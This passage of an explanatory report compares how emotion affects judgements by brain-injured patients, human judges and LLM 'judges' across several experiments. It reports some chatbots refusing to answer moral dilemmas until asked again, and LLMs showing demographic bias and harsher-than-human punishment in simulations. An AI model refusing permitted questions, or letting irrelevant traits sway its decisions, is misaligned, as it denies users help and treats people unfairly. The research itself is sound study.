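Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, reject the dual-process theory altogether. They argue that treating every yes as calculation and every no as emotion assumes that people have no other way of deciding, that each process always favours the same answer, and that neither process makes mistakes. If half of a group would pull the lever, the theory's supporters would conclude that half calculated and half followed a moral prohibition. But everyone might have calculated, with some getting it wrong, or everyone might have guessed. Researchers can't test these assumptions with an experiment that relies on them to classify the answers.

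Quinlan and Cohen argue that the process-dissociation method has the same weakness, because it has to assume which answer each inclination produces. They add that other researchers showed dilemmas from this literature to five professional philosophers, who judged that fewer than half presented a real choice between utilitarian and deontological options.

The theory also predicts that people should make fewer sacrificial judgements when they are hurried or distracted, if slow deliberation has to overcome a fast emotional response. Quinlan and Cohen describe a study of more than 1,400 people in which neither time pressure nor a distracting task made any difference. In another, participants answered immediately and then again after thinking. About seven in eight of those who finally chose the sacrifice had chosen it straight away.

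Even the evidence from brain-damaged patients is disputed. Critics argued in 2007 that the patients' injuries included an area that Greene had said helps people make sacrificial judgements, so his theory should have predicted fewer such judgements. Greene replied that the injury had removed the emotional reaction that this area would otherwise have had to overcome. Quinlan and Cohen think the theory is too flexible if it can explain a result like this.

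They prefer a theory that Cohen and colleagues developed, in which a single process compares how much the person values each option. The comparison is noisy, so people sometimes choose inconsistently. Reluctance to push someone acts as a bias towards doing nothing. Greene does not appear to have published a reply to the critique. Other researchers still use his model, including in *Third- and concerned-party positions in moral dilemmas* (July 2026). *Moral decision-making in real and sacrificial contexts* (June 2026) takes the middle position that both answers may mix emotion and deliberation.

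Koenigs and colleagues' main finding holds despite the critique, because the patients said yes more often, whatever one calls that answer. It is less certain that they did so because they had only reason left to guide them. On a single-process theory, the injury could instead have changed how much they valued the lives at stake, or weakened their bias against acting.

### From patients to machines

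The patients are the nearest human equivalent of a decision-maker without pity, but they are far from pure reasoners. Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, asked patients to choose repeatedly between artworks, chocolate bars and gambles. The patients' preferences were logically consistent, in that those who preferred A to B and B to C also tended to prefer A to C, but they varied more from one occasion to the next than other people's did. Some patients come closer to pure reasoning in one respect. Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making*, studied 18 people with damage in or near the region and found that irrelevant information, such as the size of their previous bet, affected their betting less than it affected healthy people's.

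Nearly all the moral judgements in this research concern imaginary cases, and people may act differently in real ones. Damasio and his colleagues gave a similar warning about their patients, according to a summary by the IEET, a technology-ethics institute. Quinlan and Cohen describe an experiment by Bostyn and colleagues that put participants in front of two cages of mice wired to an electroshock machine. Five mice would receive a painful but harmless shock unless the participant pressed a button to divert it to a single mouse. Only 16% left the five to be shocked, compared with 34% of those who just read about the choice. People's answers to written dilemmas did not predict what they would do.

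The comparison between these patients and machines is weakest on past experience. The patients in the main studies were injured as adults, after decades of learning from guilt, embarrassment and other people's distress. They could still recite the rules they had learned, which may be why they all refused to abandon the baby. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* describes two people whose vmPFC was injured before age 10. By their early twenties, they lacked empathy and behaved amorally. Other studies it reviews also found that social and moral reasoning was worse when the injury came earlier.

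*Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* discusses one possible reason, which is that the region helps people learn which situations go with which feelings, so someone who loses it later in life can draw on what they learned before. Another possible reason is that an early injury disrupts the growth of connected brain areas, which would have no parallel in a computer.

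A machine that never had emotions resembles the people with early injuries in having no emotional past to draw on. But children learn morality partly through feeling, and a machine doesn't have to. Programmers can write a ban on abandoning babies into a rule-based system, and an LLM's training text contains countless stories and arguments by people who felt guilt and compassion. Neither group of patients can show how well these methods replace feeling, because no patient learned right from wrong through them.

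## Does emotion make human judges kinder or harsher?

A machine judge would take the place of someone who has ordinary emotions, so the premise that emotion softens decisions needs testing on such people. Most American judges say their feelings make no difference. At her Senate confirmation hearing, the future Supreme Court justice Elena Kagan said "it's law all the way down". An earlier justice, Robert Jackson, thought dispassionate judges were as mythical as Santa Claus. *The Emotionally Intelligent Judge*, by the law professor Terry Maroney, quotes the appeals judge Richard Posner, who wrote that judges should not try to be "emotionless, like computers", because good judging may sometimes need feelings.

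### The same law for different people

*Heart Versus Head* (Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie, 2015) reports six experiments with about 1,800 judges, nearly all from the United States and the rest from Canada. At training conferences, each judge read a short hypothetical case. Every case had at least two versions, which posed the same legal question but differed in how likeable one party was. The researchers chose at random which version each judge saw.

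In one case, a Peruvian man had pasted a forged US visa into his genuine passport, and 508 judges had to decide whether this counted as forging an identification document. Some read that he was a father who wanted to earn money for his nine-year-old daughter's liver transplant. Others read that a drug cartel had hired him to track down someone who had stolen from it. His motive has no bearing on the legal definition of forgery, yet 60% of the judges who read about the cartel ruled that he had committed forgery, compared with only 44% of those who read about his daughter.

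The table gives the share of judges who ruled in the person's favour in this case and four others.

| Question for the judge | Less sympathetic person | More sympathetic person |
|---|---|---|
| Is a pasted-in visa forgery? | Cartel's man: 40% | Father of a sick child: 56% |
| Does a doctor's statement obtained after arrest excuse marijuana possession? | 19-year-old with mild seizures, on probation for beating his ex-girlfriend: 54% | Accountant dying of cancer: 84% |
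| May a jail strip-search everyone it admits? | Armed robber: 50% | Student protester: 84% |
| Should the court cancel a credit card debt? | Spring-break holidaymaker: 32% | Person caring for a sick mother: 52% |
| Should the court exclude drugs found after a disputed test? | Heroin user: 45% | Marijuana user: 56% |

Pity may have helped the father, and revulsion may have hurt the cartel's man. The visa experiment cannot show how much each mattered, because no judge read about a defendant who was neither appealing nor repellent. Across the experiments, Wistrich and colleagues found that judges favoured the more likeable person, with no general tilt towards plaintiffs or defendants.

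The strip-search case is a better sign that emotion made judges kinder. Some judges read that the robber or the student was suing on behalf of everyone the jail had searched. Support for the robber stayed at about half, while support for the student fell from 84% to 65%, although this difference was only marginally significant. Wistrich and colleagues suspect that judges saw the robber as a typical prisoner and the student as an exception, so thinking about other prisoners changed their view only of her case. If so, about half of the judges would have rejected the policy anyway, and sympathy for the student led many of the rest to reject it too.

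Ordinary cases probably leave less room for sympathy than these experiments, for which Wistrich and colleagues chose difficult legal questions and extreme contrasts between people. They also did not measure what the judges felt. A judge could have admitted the heroin because releasing a dealer seemed dangerous, without feeling any disgust. The effect was nearly absent among Canadian judges who specialised in criminal trials, of whom 74% dismissed the marijuana charge against the 19-year-old and 76% dismissed it against the dying accountant.

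In *Why Choose?*, Maroney accepts that these experiments show a general feeling of like or dislike swaying legal rulings. But she argues that we can't learn much from them about judicial emotion more broadly. A judge can dislike a defendant without being angry, and anger is the emotion most likely to make a sentence longer.

### Sentences after a lost football game

Anger about one thing can affect decisions about another. According to a 2015 review by the psychologist Jennifer Lerner and colleagues, angry people tend, without noticing, to blame others who had nothing to do with the cause of their anger. A judge might therefore be harsher on a defendant because of anger about something that happened at the weekend.

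Eren and Mocan (2018), in *Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles*, looked for this effect in Louisiana, where Louisiana State University's football team has a huge following. They collected the sentences, either custody or probation, that 209 judges gave to 9,234 young first-time offenders between 1996 and 2012, in the working weeks after Saturday games and in weeks without a game. They used betting odds to identify unexpected results. Whether a favourite wins or loses should have nothing to do with which teenagers are due in court the next week.

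When the team lost a game it was expected to win, sentences in the following week were about 32 days longer than after an expected win. The average sentence was 514 days, so the increase was about 6%. It disappeared after a week. The loss did not affect whether the judge chose custody or probation.

After a shock defeat, judges who had taken their first degree at the university added about 72 days to sentences, while those who had studied elsewhere added about 11, which was not significantly different from zero. This difference makes an emotional explanation more likely, as does the finding that other prominent teams' results had no effect. But Eren and Mocan did not measure the judges' moods, and they concede that a defeat may also have affected prosecutors or defence lawyers. The whole period included only 14 shock defeats, which were followed by 781 sentences. Eren and Mocan also cite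 Chen and Spamann, who found that asylum decisions in American immigration courts varied with the success of the local professional football team.

Good moods might also shorten sentences. Sentences were about 11 days shorter after surprise wins, but the estimate is so imprecise that the true reduction could be zero or as large as the increase after a defeat. The study therefore gives reasonable evidence that emotion can make judges harsher, but it doesn't settle whether emotion can also make them more lenient.

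Black defendants received sentences about 43 days longer after an unexpected football defeat, and white defendants about 5 days longer, though the evidence that the effect differs by race is fairly weak. Apart from the football effect, Eren and Mocan found no racial gap in sentence length after accounting for the offence and other characteristics. A sentencing program with fixed rules might be harsher than these judges on average, but football results would not affect its sentences.

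### Do hungry judges refuse parole?

People often cite *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) as proof that judges become harsh when they are hungry. The study analysed 1,112 Israeli parole board rulings by eight judges, mostly on requests for release. Each judge's day had three sessions, separated by a morning snack and lunch. Prisoners' success rate was about 65% at the start of a session, fell to nearly zero by the end, and returned to about 65% after the break.

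Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions tire judges, who then fall back on the easy answer of leaving the prisoner where he is. They did not measure mood or tiredness, and they could not tell whether food or rest made the difference. Their explanation is also about mental fatigue more than emotion.

Critics doubt that the judges became harsher. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings and learned that the order of cases was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer usually went last, and they were less likely to get parole. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after controlling for legal representation. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, points out that they did not say whether the decline was still as large.

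Glöckner's own objection is that scheduling could make a consistent judge seem harsher before a break. Rulings in a prisoner's favour took 7.4 minutes on average, while refusals took 5.2. Suppose a judge who applies the same standard all day has five minutes left before lunch and starts a case only if there is time to finish it. In Glöckner's simulation, 12% of the favourable cases are short enough, compared with 46% of the unfavourable ones. Out of 100 cases, 36 of which deserve a favourable ruling, about 4 favourable and 29 unfavourable cases would fit. Only about 13% of the rulings just before lunch would then favour the prisoner. The longer cases would wait until after the break and raise the success rate then.

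This requires the judge to guess roughly how long the next case will take. Danziger and colleagues say judges did not know the details of upcoming cases, but Glöckner thinks the thickness of a file or the presence of a lawyer could be enough of a clue. The original analysis also left out the last 5% of cases in each session, which exaggerated the fall. Danziger and colleagues report in their supporting material that the drop is about 45 percentage points, instead of 65, if the graph covers only the first 80% of cases.

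Despite these objections, the pattern is real, since all eight judges ruled for prisoners more often early in a session than late in it. It is still unknown how much of the pattern, if any, came from a change in the judges. The original effect is also suspiciously large. An experiment on mental fatigue repeated in 23 laboratories, with 2,142 participants, found almost no effect. The football study is better evidence that a judge's state of mind can make a decision harsher.

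### Who gets the empathy?

The psychologist Paul Bloom argues that empathy, like anger, is a poor guide to fair decisions. People feel it more readily for those who are near, attractive or identifiable than for strangers and people they know only as statistics. And someone who feels a victim's pain may want to punish on the victim's behalf.

*Balancing Emotional Scales*, by Kahhale, Hackel and Zaki, describes an older experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues that illustrates the problem of identifiable people. Participants who watched an interview with a terminally ill child were more likely to move that child up a treatment waiting list, although another child would lose care as a result. Kindness to the child they had seen therefore meant a severe decision for the other. The strip-search judges may have done something similar when they ruled for the student and gave less thought to everyone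 else the policy covered.

Judges also seem to favour local people. In the sixth experiment in *Heart Versus Head*, state judges decided how much extra a business owner should pay for secretly dumping toxic chemicals in a lake and poisoning a swimmer. The median award was $1 million against a polluter from the judge's own state and $1.5 million against one from a neighbouring state. Race can matter in the same way. Kahhale and colleagues cite research in which white mock jurors felt more empathy for a white defendant than for a Black one.

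### Does hearing from victims lengthen sentences?

Courts in every American state allow victim impact statements, in which victims describe before sentencing how the crime has affected their lives. If empathy for victims strengthens the wish to punish, these statements should make sentences longer. Some Supreme Court justices have worried about this. *Emotions in judging*, from How Emotions Are Made, cites a 2008 opinion in which Justice John Paul Stevens warned that sympathy for the victim could invite a verdict based on sentiment.

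Kahhale and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on 918,152 prison records for robbery, rape and assault from 21 states. States introduced victims' rights laws in different years, so the researchers could compare sentences before and after each change. They found no significant difference for any of the three crimes. However, the records do not show whether a victim spoke in a particular case, so the study could have missed an effect limited to cases where one did. The analysis also left out death-penalty cases, and some mock-trial studies have found that victims' statements influence decisions about execution.

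One explanation for the missing effect is that people already side with the victim before anyone gives a statement. Kahhale and colleagues tested this in two online experiments, with 183 and 233 participants acting as jurors. Everyone read a police report about a car burglary and assault, and some also read a statement from the victim, the defendant or both. In his statement, the defendant explained what he had done and expressed remorse. The table shows the average sentence in years.

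| What participants read | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Police report only | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Report and victim's statement | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| Report and defendant's statement | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Report and both statements | 3.2 | 3.0 |

The victim's statement lengthened sentences in the first experiment but not in the second, and the combined effect was small and not significant. The defendant's statement shortened sentences in both. Participants who read only the police report already felt strong empathy for the victim and little for the defendant. In the first experiment, they also rated the defendant 72% human on a scale from ape-like ancestor to modern person, while those who read his statement alone rated him 92%.

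These results partly support Bloom. When people hear only the facts of a violent crime, they empathize mainly with the victim, and telling them to ignore statements from both sides would leave that imbalance in place. But the results also support the reply that empathy can be widened. Participants who read both statements felt more empathy for the defendant without feeling less for the victim, and they chose shorter sentences than those who read neither.

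It is less clear that empathy caused the shorter sentences, because the defendant's statement also contained information that a court could properly consider, including his remorse. In the second experiment, participants who read the statement thought he was less likely to offend again. A decision-maker without empathy could shorten a sentence for that reason.

Another reply is that judges should rely on compassion rather than empathy, as Bloom himself prefers when reason guides it. Judges who don't share the victim's fear or rage may be calmer, but that doesn't make them impartial. Kahhale and colleagues measured "empathy" by asking participants how softhearted, touched, sympathetic and compassionate they felt, which is close to asking about compassion. Those feelings also favoured the victim until participants had heard from the defendant.

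Compassion affects more people when it changes a rule. Justice William Brennan, one of the few American judges to defend emotion openly, said empathy for people on welfare helped shape his opinion in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). The ruling requires officials to offer a hearing before they cut off anyone's welfare payments, including those of claimants they dislike.

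## Do AI judges follow the law more rigidly than human judges?

The judges in *Heart Versus Head* answered the same legal question differently depending on whom they were judging. Lawyers call the opposite practice formalism, or deciding a case from the rules and precedents (earlier decisions that guide courts in later cases) alone, without regard to sympathy or wider consequences. Researchers have twice given an LLM a case that US federal judges had already decided in an experiment, and compared the results.

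### A general's appeal

*Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) described the first of these cases, an appeal that Spamann adapted from a real case at the international tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. He ran the experiment at a Harvard programme for federal judges, who had 50 minutes to decide the appeal on an iPad and explain their decision.

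In the case, a general had sent ammunition, fuel and officers' pay to an allied armed group in Bosnia, knowing that it was killing civilians. The trial court convicted him of aiding and abetting the group's crimes and sentenced him to 27 years in prison. Both sides agreed on the main facts but disagreed about whether aiding and abetting requires help "specifically directed" at a crime. If it did, the judges had to acquit him, because his help had supported the group's war effort in general.

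Each judge received one of two precedents at random. In one, the tribunal had described aiding and abetting as acts specifically directed to assist a crime, which favoured the general. In the other, it had ruled that specific direction was unnecessary, which favoured the prosecution. Neither precedent settled the question. The first mentioned specific direction only in passing, while explaining a different kind of liability. The second concerned an officer who had helped troops of his own army and, according to the defence, had been at the scene.

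There were also two versions of the general. Ante Horvat, a Croat, deeply regretted the bloodshed and later helped lead a reconciliation commission. Borislav Vuković, a Serb, chaired a political party after the war and told the trial court he regretted only that too few of Serbia's enemies had died. Both men had given the same kind of help with the same knowledge, and their later attitudes had no bearing on the legal question.

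The study's *Online Appendix* (2026) lists every judge's vote.

| Defendant | Precedent favours | Convictions upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Horvat (sympathetic) | Defence | 3 of 6 |
| Horvat (sympathetic) | Prosecution | 4 of 11 |
| Vuković (unsympathetic) | Defence | 6 of 8 |
| Vuković (unsympathetic) | Prosecution | 7 of 7 |

Altogether, the judges upheld 87% of Vuković's convictions and 41% of Horvat's. Spamann and Klöhn report that a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The precedent made almost no difference. Judges upheld 11 of 18 convictions when it favoured the prosecution and 9 of 14 when it favoured the defence. Law professors who tried to predict the results expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant.

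The judges' written reasons dealt with the precedent, the statute and the dangers of defining the crime too broadly or too narrowly. One judge mentioned Horvat's remorse, but only to dismiss it. Three others voted to acquit but gave reasons for upholding the conviction, so they apparently entered the wrong vote. Correcting those votes would change the figures to 93% for Vuković and 53% for Horvat, which is still a wide gap.

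Horvat and Vuković differed in nationality, later career and remorse, so the experiment can't show which of these swayed the judges. Like the visa experiment in *Heart Versus Head*, it also had no neutral defendant, so it can't separate sympathy for one from dislike of the other. Several judges complained that they had too little time. But precedent also had a barely detectable effect in *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann et al., 2021), which gave a similar appeal to 299 judges from seven countries. The estimated effect was smaller than that of the defendant's legally irrelevant characteristics.

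### The same appeal before GPT-4o

*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared how 91 students from elite American law schools and 31 of the judges decided the appeal. The students' decisions depended strongly on the precedent and not on which general they read about, which was the reverse of the judges' pattern.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) then gave the case to OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. As with the students, the precedent strongly affected its decisions, but the sympathetic or unsympathetic portrayal of the general did not.

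Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. Mousicos (2025) describes some of their attempts in *Study: AI Judges Influenced by Legal Precedent, Not Sympathy*. They told the model about legal realism, the theory that emotion, social context and other factors outside the law influence judges' rulings. They also urged it to think about justice more broadly and explicitly told it to see sympathetic defendants in a different light. The model kept following the precedent. The January 2025 version of *Judge AI* reported "little success" with these techniques, and the revised abstract reports none.

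This is a little surprising, because chatbots usually take on roles easily. The material they learn from may explain it. In a 2026 lecture, summarised in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said that AI learns the "official story" of law from judicial opinions, without access to the motives behind them. For example, anyone who learned only from the reasons that the judges in Spamann's experiment wrote would conclude that the general's character hardly mattered.

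The students' decisions make it harder to attribute the model's formalism to a lack of emotion. The students presumably had ordinary feelings about a man who wished more of his enemies had died, but they set those feelings aside, perhaps because law school had taught them to argue from precedent.

### Why a formalist need not be severe

Given the same files as the real judges in the war-crimes appeal, a judge who always followed the precedent would have upheld 11 of Horvat's 17 convictions, while the real judges upheld 7. The same judge would have upheld only 7 of Vuković's 15 convictions, while the real judges upheld 13. Always following the precedent would therefore have been harsher to Horvat, the general people tend to like, and more lenient to Vuković, the one they tend to dislike.

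Across the 32 files, the formalist would have upheld 18 convictions, and the real judges upheld 20. The formalist's total depends on which precedents the files contained. The formalist would have acquitted everyone, including Vuković, if every file had contained the precedent that favoured the defence, and no one if every file had contained the other. The severity comes from the rule, as it did with the benefits agency's deadline.

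Formalism also leaves room for interpretation, since a rule has a purpose as well as a text. Suppose a café bans dogs to keep the place clean. A customer who brings in a muddy goat obeys the text but defeats the purpose. A machine that matched only the words would admit the goat, and many scholars have doubted that computers could notice such an unforeseen detail. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports five experiments on how people and LLMs decide whether somebody has broken a rule. At least some of the models responded to both text and purpose, as people do. So an LLM can follow rules closely without applying them as mechanically as the program with the 30-day deadline.

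### Which state's law applies?

The second comparison starts from an experiment in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*. Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a fictitious lawsuit over a car accident. The court was in Wyoming or South Dakota, but the accident and the parties' homes were linked to Kansas and Nebraska, so the judges had to choose between those two states' laws. Klerman and Spamann also varied whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic.

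American courts choose between states' laws in different ways. The older way is a fixed rule that applies the law of the place where the accident happened. The newer way is a standard, a looser test that calls for judgement, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Critics say the standard gives judges too much freedom to favour the side they prefer.

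Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the judges' decisions, or that the rule constrained them more than the standard did. In a later summary, they add that judges who should have used the standard tended to follow the old rule instead. Similarly, Holste and Spamann (2023), in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, found few experiments that directly test how much the law affects judges and call the measured effect "puzzlingly weak".

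Posner and Saran gave the accident case to GPT-5 in *Silicon Formalism* (2026). They report that the model followed the law every time and the judges did so 52% of the time. There were only two states to choose from, so tossing a coin would have matched the law about 50% of the time. In his lecture, Posner said that some of the judges had made factual or legal mistakes.

Posner and Saran count any departure from the law as an error. They acknowledge that this may be unfair to judges applying the standard, some of whom may have been using the discretion it allows. The 52% is therefore an imperfect measure of how often the judges were wrong, though it does show that they were far less predictable than the model.

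Sympathy doesn't explain the difference this time, because the human judges did not favour the more sympathetic party. They did tend to choose the law that Klerman and Spamann describe as fully compensating the injured plaintiff, which was expensive for the defendant. A decision that is lenient to one party in a lawsuit is usually severe to the other, so we can't tell much from GPT-5's perfect score about whether it was harsh.

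### Did the judges make a mistake?

According to a Washington Post column about the war-crimes experiments, excerpted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, the results show either the "manifest fallibility of human judges or their superior wisdom".

Posner and Saran prefer the second reading. They write that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength" (quoted in Norton and Rapoport, *Cyber-U*), because judges can depart from a rule when following it would have bad results. They also point out that GPT-4o decided much as the students did. They argue that GPT-4o must therefore be a worse judge than the professionals, unless students are better judges than professionals.

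That last argument is weak. Students may be worse judges because they have less experience of witnesses, lawyers and trials, but they may still be right to ignore whether a general is likeable. Resembling students in this respect does not make the model as bad a judge as they are.

The judges' treatment of precedent seems wiser than their treatment of the two generals. Both precedents were open to challenge, so a judge could reasonably set either aside. It is much harder to see why a man's regret after a war should change what counts as aiding and abetting during it. Regret is a common reason for a shorter sentence, but the judges could only uphold the conviction or acquit. Perhaps some thought 27 years was too long for Horvat and acquitted him because they could not reduce his sentence. If so, they did not include that motive in their reasons, which makes it difficult to challenge on appeal.

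An AI judge could have the same fault. Posner said in his lecture that LLMs produce plausible legal arguments that may not be what led to their decisions. He does not expect AI to replace judges soon, and in a close case he would rather have a human "flip the coin so we can argue about it".

Cynthia Norton, a federal bankruptcy judge who wrote the *Cyber-U* article with Rapoport, describes a practice between the two extremes. When the law and the evidence compel a decision that will set a bad precedent, Norton will "hold my nose and do it", but may add a footnote criticising the result, urge the higher court to reconsider, or warn the lawyers beforehand that they would do better to settle. Norton is therefore a formalist about the outcome, but also tries to get the law changed or avoid having to make the decision. We can't tell from these experiments whether a judge should ever depart from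 the law out of mercy, because that is a moral question.

### When language models play jurors

GPT-4o would not play a sympathetic judge, but other studies have found LLMs far from impartial. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026), 20 models decided 500 contested criminal cases, with each model playing 12 jurors of different backgrounds and political views. The simulated jurors were generally harsher on defendants with backgrounds unlike their own and more lenient toward those with similar ones.

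Wu also compared verdicts with and without a statement from the defendant. GPT-5.4 wrote the statements, which asked for sympathy, justified the defendant's conduct, expressed remorse or combined these. An expert scored the severity of each possible verdict from 0 (not guilty) to 15 (the gravest crimes). The statements made verdicts harsher on average in 15 of the 20 models. These average changes were small, at most about 0.6 points in either direction, and depending on the model, 68% to 86% of verdicts did not change.

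The results also differed between models. After hearing the statement, jurors played by Claude Opus 4.6 returned a harsher verdict in 14% of cases and a more lenient one in 8%. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 5% and 15%.

Wu suggests that the simulated jurors may treat an emotional appeal as evidence of guilt or inconsistency. The human participants in the study by Kahhale and colleagues seem to have done the opposite, since they chose much shorter sentences after reading a remorseful statement. But Kahhale's participants were choosing a sentence, whereas Wu's jurors were deciding which crime, if any, the defendant had committed. "I am sorry beyond words" is a reason to be lenient to someone who is certainly guilty, but it can sound like a confession when guilt is in doubt. Human jurors might have reacted to Wu's statements as the simulated ones did, but Wu did not test any.

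Researchers have found another kind of rigidity in AI models outside the courtroom. Hebrew University's *The Hidden Logic Behind AI's Judgments of People* (2026) describes how Valeria Lerman and Yaniv Dover compared more than 43,000 simulated decisions with those of about 1,000 people. The decisions included how much to lend a small business owner, whether to trust a babysitter and how much to donate to a charity's founder. People and models both favoured those who seemed competent, honest and kind. But people tended to form an overall impression, while the models assessed each quality separately, in what the university calls a more rigid, "by-the-book" style.

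Rigidity here refers to how a decision-maker combines evidence about a person. A lender who scores honesty and competence separately may still make an exception for someone in trouble, so the finding does not show that the models refuse to bend rules. The models' methodical style did not make them fair. When the researchers changed only a person's age, religion or gender, the models sometimes lent or donated a different amount, and some of these biases were stronger and more consistent than people's.

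### Do language models give longer sentences?

The simplest test of severity would be to compare sentence lengths. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) asked models to sentence a doctor or a receptionist who had stolen from patients in the same way. The four models that gave usable answers chose average sentences of between two and four years. For people, Liu gives only a difference from an earlier study, in which participants sentenced high-status offenders to about eight months more than low-status ones. Without the participants' average sentence, we can't tell whether the models were harsher.

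Liu was testing for the halo effect, in which a person's prestige influences unrelated judgements about them. DeepSeek V3.1 gave the doctor about 13 months more than the receptionist, a larger gap than people showed. For the other three models, the difference was about three months or less. When the models rated how likely they were to impose a death sentence, an expert witness's university also influenced them less than it had influenced people in earlier research. But those ratings ranged from 3 to 9 out of 10 when Liu repeated the question.

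The models showed a stronger "virtuous victim" effect than people, meaning a tendency to think better of someone because they have been wronged. In one scenario, a student lends a classmate an iPad and the classmate breaks it. The five models raised the student's moral character rating by 0.5 to 1.9 points on a 9-point scale. People in an earlier study rated victims about half a point higher than otherwise identical non-victims. Psychologists have proposed that this effect motivates people to help victims and punish offenders. If so, a model that rates victims more highly might also punish more, though Liu did not check whether the models with the largest effect gave longer sentences. Liu's study was small, with ten answers per question from each model, and the human figures come from experiments with different materials.

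Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, tested 16 LLMs using 1,100 Chinese court documents and the sentences that real judges had imposed. They changed details that should not affect the sentence, such as the defendant's sex and ethnicity and whether the court had broadcast the trial online. The models were inconsistent and biased throughout, especially when demographic details changed. Larger and newer models were not significantly fairer.

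Hu and colleagues also measured how far the models' sentences were from the real ones, but their measure for comparing groups of defendants doesn't distinguish sentences that are too long from those that are too short. In their invented example, the real judges gave men and women 150 months each, while a model gives men 100 and women 200. The model is off by 50 months for both groups, so it counts as equally inaccurate for both. By the same measure, a model that gave everyone 200 months would be as accurate as one that gave everyone 100.

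## Do language models decide without emotion?

In the war-crimes appeal, neither GPT-4o nor the law students took account of whether the general was likeable. Since the students had feelings, this result doesn't show that GPT-4o decided without emotion. To find out whether an LLM does, researchers have to check whether something like anger or affection changes its choices.

### How a model trained on text learns emotional responses

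Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, explain in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026) why an LLM might react emotionally even if nobody meant it to. A model predicts text better if it keeps track of what the people in it are feeling, because a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, and a desperate character makes different choices from a calm one. When developers later train the model to play a helpful assistant, they can't specify what it should do in every situation, so the model fills the gaps with what it has learned about people, including how they behave when angry or afraid.

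None of this means that the model feels anything. Suppose an LLM handles the late benefit claim. If a user asks for an irritable refusal letter, the model can describe irritation without being in an irritated state, as a human writer can. But if reading a rude letter made the model more likely to refuse the claim, it would have an emotion-like state, meaning something inside it that works as irritation does in a person. The experiments on LLMs don't show whether the model would also feel irritated, and the claimant would lose the money in either case.

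### Punishing an unfair split

In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) used the third-party punishment game to look for emotion-like states. Two players earn 30 points together. The first decides how to split them, and the second has to accept. An observer, who gains nothing from the split, receives 10 points and can spend some of them to punish the first player. Punishment takes away everything the first player earned and gives none of it to the second.

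Each participant was the observer in 60 rounds. The splits ranged from 15–15 to 20–10, and punishing cost from 0 to 9 points. Participants rated how good or bad they felt, and how strongly, after seeing each split and again after deciding.

The main study had 1,017 adult participants, and follow-up experiments had another 142. Liu and colleagues compared them with 4,068 LLM "agents", which they made by giving each of four models a description of every person in the main study, including age, gender, and questionnaire scores for traits such as depression and sensitivity to injustice. Two were reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. The other two were GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3. The versions tested came out between January 2024 and May 2025, so they are well behind the best models of late 2026.

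All four models punished more often than people did. The odds of punishing were about 12 times as high for o3-mini as for people, and about 45 times as high for DeepSeek-R1. If a person had a 30% chance of punishing a particular split, o3-mini would have about an 83% chance and DeepSeek-R1 about a 95% chance.

The models were also more rigid than people. People punished more often as the split became more unequal, while the models' punishment rate jumped between 15–15 and 16–14 and then stayed high. A player who kept one point more than a fair share was therefore likely to lose all 16. The cost of punishing also affected the models less than it did people, and GPT-3.5 punished more when punishing cost more.

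The difference in sensitivity to the price of punishing may have little to do with emotion. A point was worth only 0.01 yuan to the human participants, but a model can't spend points at all. People who let an unfair split pass because punishing was expensive were saving their own money, which isn't the same as showing pity. A judge doesn't pay for a defendant's prison sentence, so a human court would lack this kind of restraint too.

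After unfair splits, the models rated their feelings 19 to 48 points lower than people did, on a scale from −100 to 100. In the three models other than GPT-3.5, low ratings were more closely linked to punishment than they were in people. Those three also reported a bigger improvement in mood than people did after punishing somebody.

### Does asking about emotion change the decision?

A model could report outrage and punish unfairness without one causing the other, because both are common in human writing about cheats. Liu and colleagues therefore ran the game again without asking the models how they felt, and the models punished less. Asking for an emotion report increased punishment more in GPT-3.5 and the two DeepSeek models than in people, and about as much in o3-mini as in people.

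For the human comparison, 76 people made some decisions without rating their emotions, then others with ratings. They punished more when they had to report their emotions. Another 66 people solved simple sums in place of the ratings, entering their answers on an identical grid. This didn't change how often they punished, so the interruption alone doesn't explain the effect in people.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions may pass through an intermediate emotional state instead of following a fixed rule. The experiment counts against a rule such as "punish every unequal split", since that rule would give the same answer whether or not the model was asked how it felt about the split. But they report the sums only for people, and there is another explanation for the models. The question hints that the split is upsetting, and once the model has written a rating of −60, punishing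 is also the natural way to continue the text.

A model's statements about its feelings are weak evidence of whether it has any, because training can teach it to deny having emotions as easily as to report them. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* reports that ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet occasionally refused to answer moral dilemmas on the grounds that an AI has no personal feelings, then answered when the researchers asked again.

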